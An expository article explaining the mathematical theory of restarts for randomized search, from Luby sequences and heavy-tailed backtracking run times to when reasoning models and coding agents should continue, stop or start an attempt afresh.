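# When should a reasoning model restart? What the theory of randomized search says about overthinking

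## What are restarts, overthinking and looping in a reasoning model?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before its final answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. Training usually has two stages, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026). Developers first fine-tune the model on worked solutions. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the steps behind correct answers more likely. The trained model's output has two parts, separated by a special marker. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) calls them the thinking process and the response.

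An attempt is one run of such a model on one problem, from the original prompt to an answer, a cutoff or a failure. Restarting means abandoning an attempt and beginning the problem again. Computer scientists have had an exact theory of restarting since the early 1990s. It covers search algorithms that make random choices and can run for a very long time after an unlucky one. A reasoning model also makes random choices, thousands per attempt. How far the theory applies to reasoning models depends on how attempts fail and what a restart keeps from the abandoned attempt.

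### Sampling and temperature

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* calls this step sampling. The software adds the new token to the text, the model computes new probabilities from everything written so far, and the process repeats until the software draws an end marker.

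A reasoning model samples its tokens at random, so the point at which the end marker appears is random too. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) criticizes systems that predict a single length for each request, because a prompt has a distribution of output lengths. *Robust Length Prediction* (2026) reports that the same prompt and settings produce noticeably different lengths in mathematics, coding and chat. The first few tokens can greatly affect the rest of the output. If they begin a proof by induction, the next five thousand tokens may all belong to that argument, while a second attempt at the same prompt may begin with a substitution and never mention induction.

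Temperature is a setting that controls how random the draws are. At temperature τ, the software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. For example, three candidate tokens might have probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at temperature 1. These become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at temperature 2. As the temperature falls to zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding.

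On a shared server, repeated attempts at the same prompt often differ even with greedy decoding, which should make them identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) traces most of the variation to batching. The server processes a request together with other users' requests, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because of rounding, the sum depends on that order. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference in the sum is enough to change which one is chosen, and the texts diverge from there.

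### Las Vegas and Monte Carlo algorithms

Theorists classify randomized algorithms by what chance affects. A Las Vegas algorithm always returns a right answer, but its running time is random. The standard example is quicksort with random pivots, which always sorts the list but takes longer on some runs than others. A Monte Carlo algorithm runs for a fixed time and is sometimes wrong, like a primality test that declares a number prime if it passes twenty random checks.

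The theory of restarts concerns Las Vegas algorithms. Ashur and Har-Peled (2025), in *Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe*, use the term broadly enough to include an algorithm that finishes after one second with probability 1/100 and otherwise runs forever. Interrupting such an algorithm is safe because its only possible failure is to run forever, and if it halts by itself, the result is correct.

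A reasoning model gives no such guarantee. Its running time is random, and a finished attempt can give a wrong answer that looks right. A verifier, such as a set of unit tests or a proof checker, addresses this by accepting or rejecting each answer. If the model tries again after every rejection and returns only an accepted answer, the model and verifier together form a Las Vegas algorithm, provided that each attempt has some chance of success. The guarantee is only as reliable as the verifier, since unit tests that miss a bug will accept a faulty program. Many everyday questions put to a chatbot have no verifier, so if a second attempt gives a different answer, something else has to choose between the two.

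### Completion time and its distribution

The completion time T of an attempt is the number of tokens or model calls it needs to reach a correct result, and T is infinite if it never does. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, apply this definition to coding agents, which are language models that read files, edit code and run commands in a loop. They run the tests after each of the agent's actions and record the first state that passes. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, also study coding agents but use test results from the final version of the code. The two conventions usually agree, but they differ when an agent fixes a bug at call 12 and breaks the code again at call 20. T is then 12 under the first convention, while the attempt counts as a failure under the second.

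Output length is the number of tokens an attempt produces before it stops, whether or not its answer is correct. An attempt that stops after 3,000 tokens with a wrong answer has an output length of 3,000 but an infinite completion time.

Four ideas describe how T varies between attempts. An invented example illustrates most of them. A model makes 100 attempts at one problem, each with a cutoff of 16,000 tokens. It gives the right answer in 55 attempts and a wrong answer in 25, and the other 20 are still running at the cutoff.

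The cumulative distribution F(t) = P(T ≤ t) is the chance that an attempt has succeeded by t tokens. If 30 of the 100 attempts have a correct answer by 4,000 tokens, the estimate of F(4,000) is 0.30.

The hazard is the chance of success at the next step for an attempt that has not succeeded yet, or in symbols

λ(u) = P(T = u | T ≥ u).

For single tokens it is tiny, so it is easier to think in blocks. If 7 of the 70 attempts without a success at 4,000 tokens succeed before 5,000, the hazard over that block is 10 percent. (The 70 include any attempts that have already stopped on a wrong answer. Someone watching a live attempt can leave those out, which gives a higher figure.)

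A distribution has a heavy tail when very large values are much more common than exponential decay would allow. Suppose half of all attempts need more than 1,000 tokens. Under exponential decay, the share still unfinished might halve with every further 1,000 tokens, and about one attempt in 65,000 would pass 16,000. If the share halves only when the token count doubles, one in 32 passes 16,000. The hazard, which is the chance that an unfinished attempt ends at the next token, is constant in the exponential case. It falls in the heavy-tailed case, so the longer an attempt has run, the longer it is likely to keep running. A heavy tail can also make the mean infinite, even when most attempts are short. Ashur and Har-Peled give the example of a running time that equals i steps with probability proportional to 1/i², which is a single step 61 percent of the time.

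A cutoff right-censors the data, meaning that if an attempt is stopped at 16,000 tokens, we know only that its completion time exceeds 16,000. In the example, F(16,000) is 0.55, but F(32,000) could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.75, depending on how many of the 20 attempts still running at the cutoff would have succeeded by 32,000 tokens. Counting them all as permanent failures assumes the lowest value. Dropping them from the sample is worse, because it raises the estimate of F(16,000) from 55/100 to 55/80, or about 0.69.

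### What people mean by restarting

At least three different acts go by this name, and results about one of them do not automatically hold for the others.

A cold restart is a new attempt from the original prompt and the original state, with nothing kept from earlier attempts. Restarts in the classical theory are of this kind. Ashur and Har-Peled specify fresh randomness for each run, which makes it independent of all earlier runs, and they assume that restarting adds no overhead. That assumption is less clearly true for a coding agent, which loses what it learned from reading files and running tests and has to repeat that work.

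In a self-restart, the model starts its solution over inside the same chain of thought. The abandoned work stays in the context and affects the probability of every new token, even though the model may write that it is starting afresh. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model, OpenThinker-3 1.5B, working on a problem from the AIME, an American school mathematics contest. The task was to count the arrangements of the digits 1 to 8 that form a number divisible by 22. The model made a mistake in the rule for divisibility by 11, reached a contradiction, began its analysis again, and made the same mistake. It repeated this cycle several times. Independent attempts could also have shared the error, but the earlier attempts would not have made it more likely in the later ones.

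A state-preserving restart keeps some of the old attempt's output but discards its reasoning. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, built one for coding agents. The new attempt starts without the old conversation, but it can inspect the old code edits and choose whether to apply them. The prompt describes these edits as an unverified lead. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) uses a simpler version, in which a supervising program restarts an agent that has crashed or shown no activity for 30 minutes. The agent gets a new conversation and must work out its situation from the files in its workspace. Jain and Vedam treat a reset that keeps edits as a separate action from a clean restart, with its own chance of success. That seems right, because the kept edits can contain mistakes as easily as progress.

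What triggers a restart doesn't determine how much reasoning it keeps. In *Re²* (2026), Wang, Xu and colleagues trained models to start over when a solution was going badly, which the models had done in only 0.5 percent of cases before this training. The model triggers the restart, but sampling begins again from the problem, so it is a cold restart rather than a self-restart. Some methods fall between the categories because they keep only part of the reasoning. In *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Chen, Yu and colleagues use a second model to find the first serious error in a chain, cut the chain just before it, and resample from there.

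### Three ways for an attempt to go wrong

Overthinking is reasoning past the point where it helps. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) measures it by cutting a finished chain of reasoning after each step and forcing the model to answer from the reasoning so far. The paper treats the reasoning up to the first correct answer as what the model needed. It labels the rest verbose overthinking if the final answer is still correct, and harmful overthinking if the final answer is wrong. This method requires knowing the correct answer, so it can't be used to decide when to stop a live attempt. It can also count a lucky guess as a correct early answer, which would happen a quarter of the time if the model guessed blindly among four options.

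Papers use the term "overthinking" differently. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for going over results the model has already established. If a model has a complete correct solution and keeps searching, *ARBOR* classes that as underthinking, because the model is abandoning a good solution.

Looping is repetition without progress. Pipis and colleagues count a response as looping if some sequence of 30 consecutive units of text appears in it at least 20 times. This rule is easy to apply and catches verbatim repetition, but a model can also repeat its reasoning in different words. Li and colleagues give an example from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, working on a logic-grid puzzle. Around step 87, the model rederives in new words what it had already derived at step 68. A search for repeated phrases finds no match between the two passages.

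An attempt can also be stuck on a wrong line of reasoning without repeating itself. Chen and colleagues use the term "thinking trap" for an early wrong commitment, such as an unjustified assumption, that later checking fails to undo. The model works out the consequences of the error, often competently, and its verification steps test those consequences instead of the original assumption. Such a chain may look sounder than a looping one, and it may end promptly with a confident wrong answer.

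A model underthinks, in the ordinary sense, when it drops a line of reasoning that could still have succeeded, which is the opposite of being stuck. Li and colleagues distinguish these premature switches from justified ones, in which the model leaves a line that could no longer succeed. The wording of a chain does little to tell the two apart. Half of the steps that words like "alternatively" had marked as possible underthinking left a branch from which no correct solution was reachable.

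### Continue, stop or start again

These problems call for different responses. An attempt that already has the right answer should stop, one that is trapped might do better from a fresh start, and one that is slow should continue. From outside, all three can look like a long chain of reasoning with no final answer. The central question is whether to use the next token to continue, give an answer or start again, given how many tokens the attempt has already used.

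Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which a coding agent with a budget of 75,000 tokens has used 20,000 on a software issue, and a monitor rates its chances as poor. The 20,000 tokens can't be recovered, so the decision depends on whether the remaining 55,000 are more likely to produce a solution if the agent continues or if it starts over.

Jain and Vedam give the comparison in terms of F. Suppose that attempts are independent, that restarting costs nothing, and that all anyone knows about the current attempt is that it has not succeeded after t tokens. With r tokens left, a fresh attempt succeeds with probability F(r), and the current one with probability

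C(t, r) = [F(t + r) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)].

Restarting is better exactly when F(r) is larger than C(t, r). In an invented version of the coding case, F is 0.10 at 20,000 tokens, 0.50 at 55,000 and 0.60 at 75,000. Continuing then succeeds with probability 0.56, and a fresh start with probability 0.50. If F is instead 0.30, 0.50 and 0.55 at those points, the probability for continuing drops to 0.36, while a fresh start stays at 0.50. Most successes come early in the second case, so an attempt still running at 20,000 tokens will probably fail even with another 55,000.

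But F is usually unknown, and a single attempt that has not yet succeeded gives little information about it. Jain and Vedam show this with two imaginary tasks. On the first, every attempt succeeds at the call after the present one, and a fresh attempt would not have time to finish. On the second, an attempt either succeeds at its first call or never does. An observer who has seen only calls without success cannot tell which task this is, and so cannot tell whether to continue, as the first task requires, or restart, as the second does.

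A model with a verifier should stop when the verifier accepts its answer. Without a verifier, according to Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, the choice between stopping with an answer and continuing depends on two probabilities at the same point in the chain: that the answer the model would give now is correct, and that the answer it will eventually give is correct. Even if the eventual answer is likely to be correct, that is no reason to continue when the current answer is more likely to be correct.

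Neither always continuing nor always restarting is best for every model. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) compared the two policies on mathematical problems. Restarting lost fewer solvable trials for Muse Spark 1.2 and GPT-5.5, while continuing lost fewer for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8.

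## When does restarting make a random search faster?

A model with a limited number of tokens left should restart when a new attempt is more likely than the current one to succeed before they run out. The classical theory of restarts has no such limit. The search continues until it succeeds, and the aim is to find the cutoff length for attempts that minimizes the average total computation. The theory assumes that attempts are independent, that restarting takes no computation, and that a verifier recognizes a success as soon as it occurs.

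### The cost of a fixed cutoff

Suppose that every attempt stops at c tokens if it has not succeeded by then, and a cold restart follows. An attempt always produces its first token. It produces the second only if it has not succeeded at the first, and in general it produces token t + 1 with probability 1 − F(t). Adding these probabilities up to the cutoff gives the average length of one attempt:

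E[min(T, c)] = Σ (1 − F(t)), for t from 0 to c − 1.

Let E[T_c] be the average total over all attempts. The first attempt costs the amount above. With probability 1 − F(c) it fails, and the search is then back where it began, with the same expected cost still to come:

E[T_c] = E[min(T, c)] + (1 − F(c)) × E[T_c].

Solving for E[T_c] gives

E[T_c] = [Σ (1 − F(t)), for t from 0 to c − 1] / F(c).

The search needs 1/F(c) attempts on average, so the formula multiplies the average number of tokens per attempt by the average number of attempts. Ashur and Har-Peled write the same quantity as the average length of a successful attempt plus c tokens for every failed one. They also use a cruder upper bound, c/F(c), which counts the full c tokens even for the successful attempt. This bound is close when most attempts fail.

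Two of the assumptions are easy to relax. If each restart uses s extra tokens, as it may for a coding agent, the average total rises by s times the average number of restarts, which is (1 − F(c))/F(c). A reasoning model can also stop on a wrong answer well before the cutoff, so the numerator should then be the average number of tokens an attempt actually produces, which is smaller than the sum above.

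### Why one cutoff is enough

It might seem wise to vary the cutoff, for instance by giving later attempts more time. Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman proved in 1993 that this gains nothing if F is known. No sequence of cutoffs has a lower average cost than the best single cutoff repeated forever. (The best cutoff may be infinite, in which case the search should never restart.)

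Ashur and Har-Peled argue that when the searcher knows F, the best cutoff is the same for every attempt. Attempts are independent and a failure adds nothing to what the searcher knows about F, so after each failure the searcher faces the original problem again. This argument doesn't hold when F is unknown, because the searcher then learns something about F from each failure. For that case, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman designed a universal schedule of varying cutoffs.

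Drawing the cutoff at random doesn't help either. Pal and Reuveni (2016) showed in *First Passage Under Restart* that the average time under a random cutoff is a weighted average of the times under the fixed cutoffs it might produce, so it can't beat the best of them. The one real extension is to pause attempts and resume them later instead of discarding them, but according to Ashur and Har-Peled this improves on plain restarting by at most a constant factor.

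### Three distributions, three answers

Suppose an attempt succeeds at 1,000 tokens with probability 1/2, and otherwise at 100,000. Without restarts, the search takes 50,500 tokens on average. If it restarts whenever an attempt reaches 1,000 tokens without succeeding, each attempt uses 1,000 tokens and half of them succeed, so the average total is 1,000/0.5 = 2,000 tokens.

The gain in this two-speed example depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 999, the search never succeeds. For any c from 1,000 to just below 100,000, the formula reduces to 1,000 + c. A cutoff of 10,000 therefore gives an average of 11,000 tokens, far fewer than never restarting, and a cutoff of 49,500 breaks even. At 99,000 the average is 100,000 tokens, about twice as many as never restarting, because the search keeps abandoning slow attempts shortly before they would succeed.

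If the hazard is constant at one chance in 10,000 per token, an uninterrupted search takes 10,000 tokens on average. With a cutoff at 1,000, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.0952 and uses 952 tokens on average, so the average with restarts is 952/0.0952, which is again 10,000. The result is the same at every cutoff because, if p is the hazard, the sum in the numerator equals F(c)/p, so F(c) cancels and leaves 1/p. An attempt that has run for a long time is, on average, as far from success as a new one, so restarting doesn't change the average. If restarting takes any extra tokens, it makes the search slower.

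Finally, suppose that every attempt takes exactly 10,000 tokens. F(c) is then zero for every shorter cutoff, so a search with such a cutoff never ends. Restarting can also slow the search when lengths vary. If completion times are spread evenly between 5,000 and 15,000 tokens, the average without restarts is 10,000, but a cutoff at 10,000 raises it to 17,500. Ashur and Har-Peled note that for any evenly spread distribution the best cutoff is the upper end of the range, which means never restarting.

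### Conditions for a gain

An exact test follows from the formula. Let m(c) be the expected remaining time of an attempt that has not succeeded after c tokens. Stopping at c saves m(c) tokens, on average, in each attempt that gets that far, so

E[min(T, c)] = E[T] − (1 − F(c)) × m(c).

Dividing by F(c) and comparing the result with E[T] shows that a cutoff at c lowers the average exactly when m(c) > E[T], that is, when an attempt that has reached c without success needs longer, on average, than a new one. In the two-speed example, an attempt still running just after 1,000 tokens needs 99,000 more, while a new attempt needs 50,500 on average. By 49,500 tokens the remaining time has fallen to 50,500, so a cutoff there breaks even. If E[T] is infinite, any cutoff that some attempts finish within lowers the average by making it finite. Wörz and Lorenz (2021), in *Evidence for Long-Tails in SLS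 Algorithms*, state an equivalent condition in terms of quantiles.

Cebrián and Cantador (2007), in *Exploiting Heavy Tails in Training Times of Multilayer Perceptrons*, applied the test to a small neural network trained on a thyroid disease database. They trained it 1,000 times from random initial weights. Training took 889 epochs on average, with a standard deviation of 1,566, because some initial weights led to poor solutions that the network escaped slowly or never. At most points in training, the expected remaining time was longer than the expected time from a fresh start. Restarting after 418 epochs, the best cutoff, reduced the average to 547.

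The hazard is a rougher guide. If it never falls, an attempt in progress is always expected to finish at least as soon as a new one, so no cutoff helps. If it falls towards zero, the expected remaining time grows without limit and eventually exceeds E[T]. Wörz and Lorenz proved that restarts help in that case, under mild technical conditions. Their theorem covers the lognormal distribution, whose hazard rises before it falls. Restarts can also help when the hazard falls only temporarily, as in the two-speed example, where it is 1/2 at token 1,000, then zero until token 100,000, where it is 1.

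Physicists, who study the same problem under the name "first passage under restart", found a third condition. One example they study is a diffusing particle that keeps returning to its starting point until it hits a target. Their restarts often come at random moments, at a constant average rate. Pal and Reuveni showed that rare restarts of this kind lower the mean completion time if the completion time without restarts has a standard deviation larger than its mean, and raise it if the standard deviation is smaller.

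A random interruption is more likely to fall in a long attempt than in a short one, so the average time remaining is E[T²]/(2E[T]). Restarting helps if this exceeds E[T], the mean time for a new attempt. Since E[T²] is the variance plus the square of the mean, that happens exactly when the standard deviation exceeds the mean. *First passage under restart for discrete space and time* (2021) derives a corresponding criterion, which also depends only on the mean and variance, for processes that advance in separate steps, as text generation does.

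The two-speed example narrowly fails this test, with a standard deviation of 49,500 and a mean of 50,500, a ratio of 0.98. At a random interruption, an average of 49,510 tokens remain, slightly fewer than a fresh attempt needs, so rare random restarts slightly raise the mean. Yet the cutoff at 1,000 tokens reduces the mean by 96 percent. Random restarts also help if they are frequent enough. An average of one per 1,300 tokens lowers the mean to about 4,300.

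A ratio above 1 therefore guarantees that some fixed cutoff will help, but a fixed cutoff can also help when the ratio is below 1. The physics literature is sometimes imprecise about this. Pal, Eliazar and Reuveni write in *First passage under restart with branching* (2018) that restarts increase the mean whenever the ratio is below 1. That is true of rare random restarts, but the two-speed example shows that it isn't true of restarts in general.

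The ratio is also a way to test a chosen cutoff. If the standard deviation of the total time is larger than its mean, the cutoff is not the best one. Pal and Reuveni proved that this never happens at the best fixed cutoff. If it did, adding rare random restarts would lower the mean further, which is impossible because no restart policy has a lower mean than the best fixed cutoff. In the two-speed example, a cutoff at 1,000 gives a total time with a mean of 2,000 and a standard deviation of 1,414.

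### Backtracking search

The best-known evidence that real searches have such distributions comes from programs that solve logical and scheduling puzzles. A backtracking program assigns a value to one variable at a time, and when it reaches a contradiction, it goes back and changes an earlier choice. It searches systematically, so given enough time it either finds a solution or proves that there is none.

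Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000), in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, added a little randomness to three leading programs of this kind. Each program used a rule of thumb to rank the possible next choices, and the modified version picked at random among those ranked equal or nearly equal. They then ran a program up to 10,000 times on the same problem, so all the variation between runs came from the program's random choices.

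One task was to complete an 11-by-11 Latin square, a grid in which every symbol appears once in each row and column, with 30 percent of the cells already filled in. Half of the runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5 percent were still unfinished after 100,000 backtracks. The average number of backtracks did not settle as more runs were added. In a school timetabling problem, 80 percent of runs finished within 1,000 backtracks, but 5 percent had not finished after a million.

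On most of the solvable problems that needed substantial search, the share of runs longer than x fell roughly as x^(−α), a power law. A smaller exponent α means a heavier tail, and if α is 1 or less, the mean run length is infinite. Gomes and colleagues estimated exponents between 0.15 and 0.47 for four Latin squares, 0.22 for school timetabling and 0.10 for a problem of assigning registers in a compiler. At 0.10, allowing ten times as many backtracks reduces the share of unfinished runs by only about a fifth. Better backtracking made the tail less heavy but did not remove it: for a problem in logistics planning, the exponent was 0.36 with a solver called Satz and 0.67 with Relsat, which analyzes each contradiction to decide how far back to go. The power law is an approximation, since the number of possible assignments is finite and the true means must be too, but it holds over several orders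 of magnitude.

The table shows how the average total number of backtracks on the logistics problem depends on the cutoff. It lists the values Gomes and colleagues measured with Satz next to the simple estimate c/F(c).

| Cutoff (backtracks) | Runs that succeed | Measured average total | c/F(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 147,816 | 133,000 |
| 8 | 0.16% | 5,509 | 5,000 |
| 16 | 0.9% | 1,861 | 1,800 |
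| 32 | 1.4% | 2,405 | 2,300 |
| 250 | 1.8% | 13,456 | 13,900 |
| 128,000 | 32% | 307,550 | 400,000 |

The best of these cutoffs is 16 backtracks, even though more than 99 percent of runs fail at that length. The runs are so short that a hundred failures take little effort. Raising the cutoff from 16 to 250 multiplies the total effort by seven, because each run takes fifteen times the effort but is only twice as likely to succeed. Lowering it from 16 to 4 multiplies the total effort by nearly eighty. The estimate c/F(c) is close to the measured effort except at the longest cutoff, where many runs succeed long before they reach it.

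Gomes and colleagues also compared randomized restarts with the original programs, which had neither randomness nor restarts.

| Problem | Original program | With randomized restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics planning | 108 minutes | 95 seconds |
| Circuit design, 32 gates | over 24 hours | 165 seconds |
| Circuit design, 31 gates | over 24 hours | 17 minutes |
| Sports schedule, 14 teams | 411 seconds | 250 seconds |
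| Sports schedule, 16 teams | over 24 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Sports schedule, 18 teams | over 48 hours | about 22 hours |
| Stacking blocks | 30 minutes | 23 minutes |

These speedups mix the effect of restarts with that of randomness, because the original program makes the same choices every time. Its time on one problem is a single draw that may have been unlucky. The table of cutoffs is cleaner evidence because the program is randomized in every row, and the work falls by a factor of 165 between the longest cutoff and the best. The solution times also depend on a good cutoff, which Gomes and colleagues found from thousands of earlier runs on the same problem where possible, and by trial and error on the hardest problems. The block-stacking problem had no sign of a heavy tail and restarts gained little, which is consistent with the theory.

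### How an early mistake makes a heavy tail

In many of these problems, a few critical variables largely determine the rest. The run is short if the program happens to set them well at the start, but after a bad early choice the program can spend an enormous number of steps rearranging less important variables, which cannot fix the error. The thinking traps of reasoning models are similar, although a chain of thought does not search systematically.

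Gomes, Fernández and colleagues (2005), in *Statistical Regimes Across Constrainedness Regions*, turned this explanation into a calculation. The possible sequences of choices form a tree, and a wrong choice takes the program into a subtree that contains no solution. The program must search all of it before it can back out. Suppose that the probability of entering a subtree of depth N falls off as e^(−bN), and that searching one takes k^N steps. A run then lasts longer than x steps if it enters a subtree deeper than ln x / ln k. The probability of that is proportional to

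e^(−b ln x / ln k) = x^(−b / ln k).

This is a power law with exponent α = b / ln k. Deeper subtrees are exponentially rarer but take exponentially longer to search, and these two rates together determine the exponent. On one randomly generated problem, b was 0.408, so each extra level of depth was about a third less likely than the one before, and k was 4.83, so each level took almost five times as long to search. The formula predicts an exponent of 0.26, and the exponent measured from the running times was 0.27. On a second problem, the predicted and measured exponents were both 0.44.

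The heavy tail disappeared when the problems had more constraints. On tightly constrained problems, nearly every run was long, the depths of the empty subtrees no longer followed an exponential distribution, and very long runs became exponentially rare. So the problems with heavy tails were not the hardest on average. Some of the longest runs came from loosely constrained problems, because an empty subtree there has few contradictions to cut the search short. Restarting helps most on problems where runs are often short but occasionally extremely long.

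Restarts remove the tail however heavy it is. For the total to exceed s steps, each of the first ⌊s/c⌋ runs must fail (the brackets mean rounding down), and the runs are independent, so

P(total > s) ≤ (1 − F(c))^⌊s/c⌋.

The right-hand side shrinks exponentially as s grows. In the 2000 experiments on a 20-by-20 Latin square, about 70 percent of the uninterrupted runs were unfinished after 300 backtracks. With a restart every four backtracks, the failure rate after 300 backtracks was about 0.01 percent. This implies that each short run succeeded only about 12 percent of the time, but 300 backtracks allow 75 such runs.

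All of this concerns problems that have a solution. A backtracking program has to search the entire tree to prove that a problem has none, and Gomes and colleagues found no heavy tails in the run times for the unsolvable problems they tried in 2000.

### Smaller gains in local search

A local search program starts by giving every variable a random value, then changes one variable at a time, usually to satisfy a condition that the current assignment violates. Gomes and colleagues found no heavy tail when they ran the local search program Walksat on the same logistics problem that had produced one with Satz. They cite Holger Hoos's finding that the running times of local search generally fit an exponential distribution, which has a constant hazard. This is plausibly because local search can undo any choice at the next step, so a bad start soon stops mattering.

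In *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT*, Lorenz and Nickerl (2019) measured how much restarts could speed up ProbSAT, a successful local search program. They ran it 300 times on each of 1,632 random logical formulas, chosen to be solvable but often hard. Restarting at the best fixed cutoff for each formula would have made the program 1.39 times as fast on average. This figure is probably slightly too high, because they picked each cutoff and measured its benefit on the same 300 runs.

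In practice, nobody has 300 earlier runs on a new formula. Lorenz and Nickerl therefore trained a machine-learning system to predict the distribution of running times from features of the formula, and computed a cutoff from the prediction. On 99 new formulas, ProbSAT ran 1.06 times as fast with the predicted cutoffs as without restarts. The system recommended restarts for 69 of these formulas, and the speedup was 1.22 on the 33 of those 69 with the longest runs. Some of the possible speedup was lost before the prediction step, when they replaced the measured running times with smooth fitted curves. This lowered the best possible speedup from 1.39 to at most 1.30, because the curves missed details that matter for choosing a cutoff.

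A local search program's run times can have a heavier tail if a random choice made at the start stays fixed for the whole run. Wörz and Lorenz studied a technique that adds extra clauses to a formula before the search begins. The clauses follow logically from the formula, so they leave its solutions unchanged, but they can make the search much faster or slower. For each formula, they generated 5,000 versions with different random additions and measured the average difficulty of each version. A lognormal distribution fitted the results for 225 of 230 formulas with a simple random-walk program and for 48 of 55 with ProbSAT. Since the lognormal hazard falls to zero, their theorem implies that restarts should help, provided that each restart draws new clauses. They did not measure the size of the gain.

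*Faster Sampling-Based Motion Planning via Restarts* (Amato, Ashur and Har-Peled, 2025) tested restarts on robot motion planners that look for a path by growing a network of randomly sampled positions. If the early samples grow the network in an unhelpful direction, the planner may take far longer to find a narrow opening. On tasks where running times varied widely, such as steering a block through a small hole in a wall, restarts often made the planner at least three times as fast. In some cases they also increased the share of runs that finished within 3,000 seconds sixfold. The success rates are more informative than the average times, which leave out the runs that never finished. Restarts did not help in a two-dimensional maze where every run took about the same time.

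## How should restarts be scheduled when the running time is unknown?

Finding the best fixed cutoff requires knowing F, which the searcher rarely knows for a new problem. The fastest successful attempts might take 500 tokens or 50,000. In their 1993 paper, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman also gave a single list of cutoffs to use in order. Its expected running time is never too far from that of the best fixed cutoff, whatever F is.

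### The Luby sequence

The list begins 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, and the first 8 comes in 15th place. Each number is the length of one run, in multiples of a unit that the searcher chooses. Two copies of the list, followed by double its largest number, make the next longer list, so 1 becomes 1, 1, 2, which becomes 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4. Ashur and Har-Peled describe an equivalent rule, in which one counts upwards from 1 and writes down, at each number, every power of two that divides it, so 3 gives 1 and 4 gives 1, 2, 4.

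The sequence spends equal time on every length. The first 15 runs consist of eight of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8, so each length takes 8 units of time in total.

The main idea of the proof is that the Luby sequence spends about the same total time on each run length it tries. Suppose the best cutoff is c and a run of that length succeeds with probability p. Repeating such runs until one succeeds takes about c/p steps, which we can call W. A search that follows the Luby sequence needs about 1/p runs of length c or more. By then, it has spent roughly W steps on runs of about length c and roughly W on each of the other lengths it has tried. There are about log₂ W of these lengths, so the total is around W log₂ W steps. Scaman (2023) quotes the exact theorem in *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities*.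 It states that the average running time is at most 192 ℓ (log₂ ℓ + 5), where ℓ is the average running time with the best cutoff.

No schedule can avoid the logarithm for every F. Suppose the searcher knows W but not c. The best cutoff could be one unit, which succeeds with probability 1/W, or W units, which always succeeds, or anything in between. To cover a cutoff of c, the schedule needs about W/c runs at least that long. Its longest run must be at least W, its second longest at least W/2, its third longest at least W/3, and so on. These lengths add up to W(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/W), which is about W ln W. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proved that for any fixed schedule and any ℓ, there is an F for which the best possible expected running time is ℓ but the schedule's is at least (ℓ log₂ ℓ)/8. The worst F depends on the schedule, so another schedule can beat theirs on many distributions.

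### Choosing the unit

In the two-speed example, an attempt is equally likely to need 1,000 or 100,000 tokens. Restarting at the best cutoff uses 2,000 tokens on average, while never restarting uses 50,500. The average for the Luby sequence depends on how many tokens its unit represents.

| Unit (tokens) | Average total (tokens) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19,600 |
| 100 | 13,750 |
| 999 | 6,730 |
| 1,000 | 2,170 |
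| 10,000 | 12,660 |

With a unit of 1,000 tokens, every run is long enough to succeed, and the sequence uses only 8 percent more tokens than the best cutoff. With a unit of 100, a run needs at least 10 units to succeed, and the first run that long is the 31st, at 16 units. The search uses 6,400 tokens before that run begins, and the run has only an even chance of succeeding quickly. A unit of 999 tokens is one token too short, which triples the number of tokens used, although real distributions seldom have such a sharp threshold. The sequence fixes the order and relative lengths of the runs, but the searcher still has to choose the unit.

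If there is no limit on total tokens, it is safer to guess too small a unit than too large a one. With a unit a thousand times too small, the schedule uses 19,600 tokens, because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the error. With a unit that is too large, the penalty grows in direct proportion to the error, because every failed run wastes at least one whole unit.

When the budget is limited, guessing too low a unit can make success impossible. If the search must stop after 6,000 tokens, the schedule with a unit of 100 never succeeds, a single uninterrupted attempt succeeds half the time, and the schedule with a unit of 1,000 succeeds 97 percent of the time. Jain and Vedam prove more generally that if the longest run in a schedule is shorter than the budget, then for some F the schedule always fails but an uninterrupted attempt can succeed. This is compatible with the guarantee of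 Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman, which concerns the average time of a search that continues until it succeeds.

*Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) traces the logarithm to two unknowns. Since W = c/p, its logarithm is the sum of log c, which comes from not knowing how short a useful run can be, and log(1/p), which comes from not knowing how long a run may need to be. A searcher who knows a minimum useful length can use it as the unit of length and reduce the first term. The second term remains, because a cap on the run length could exclude every solution.

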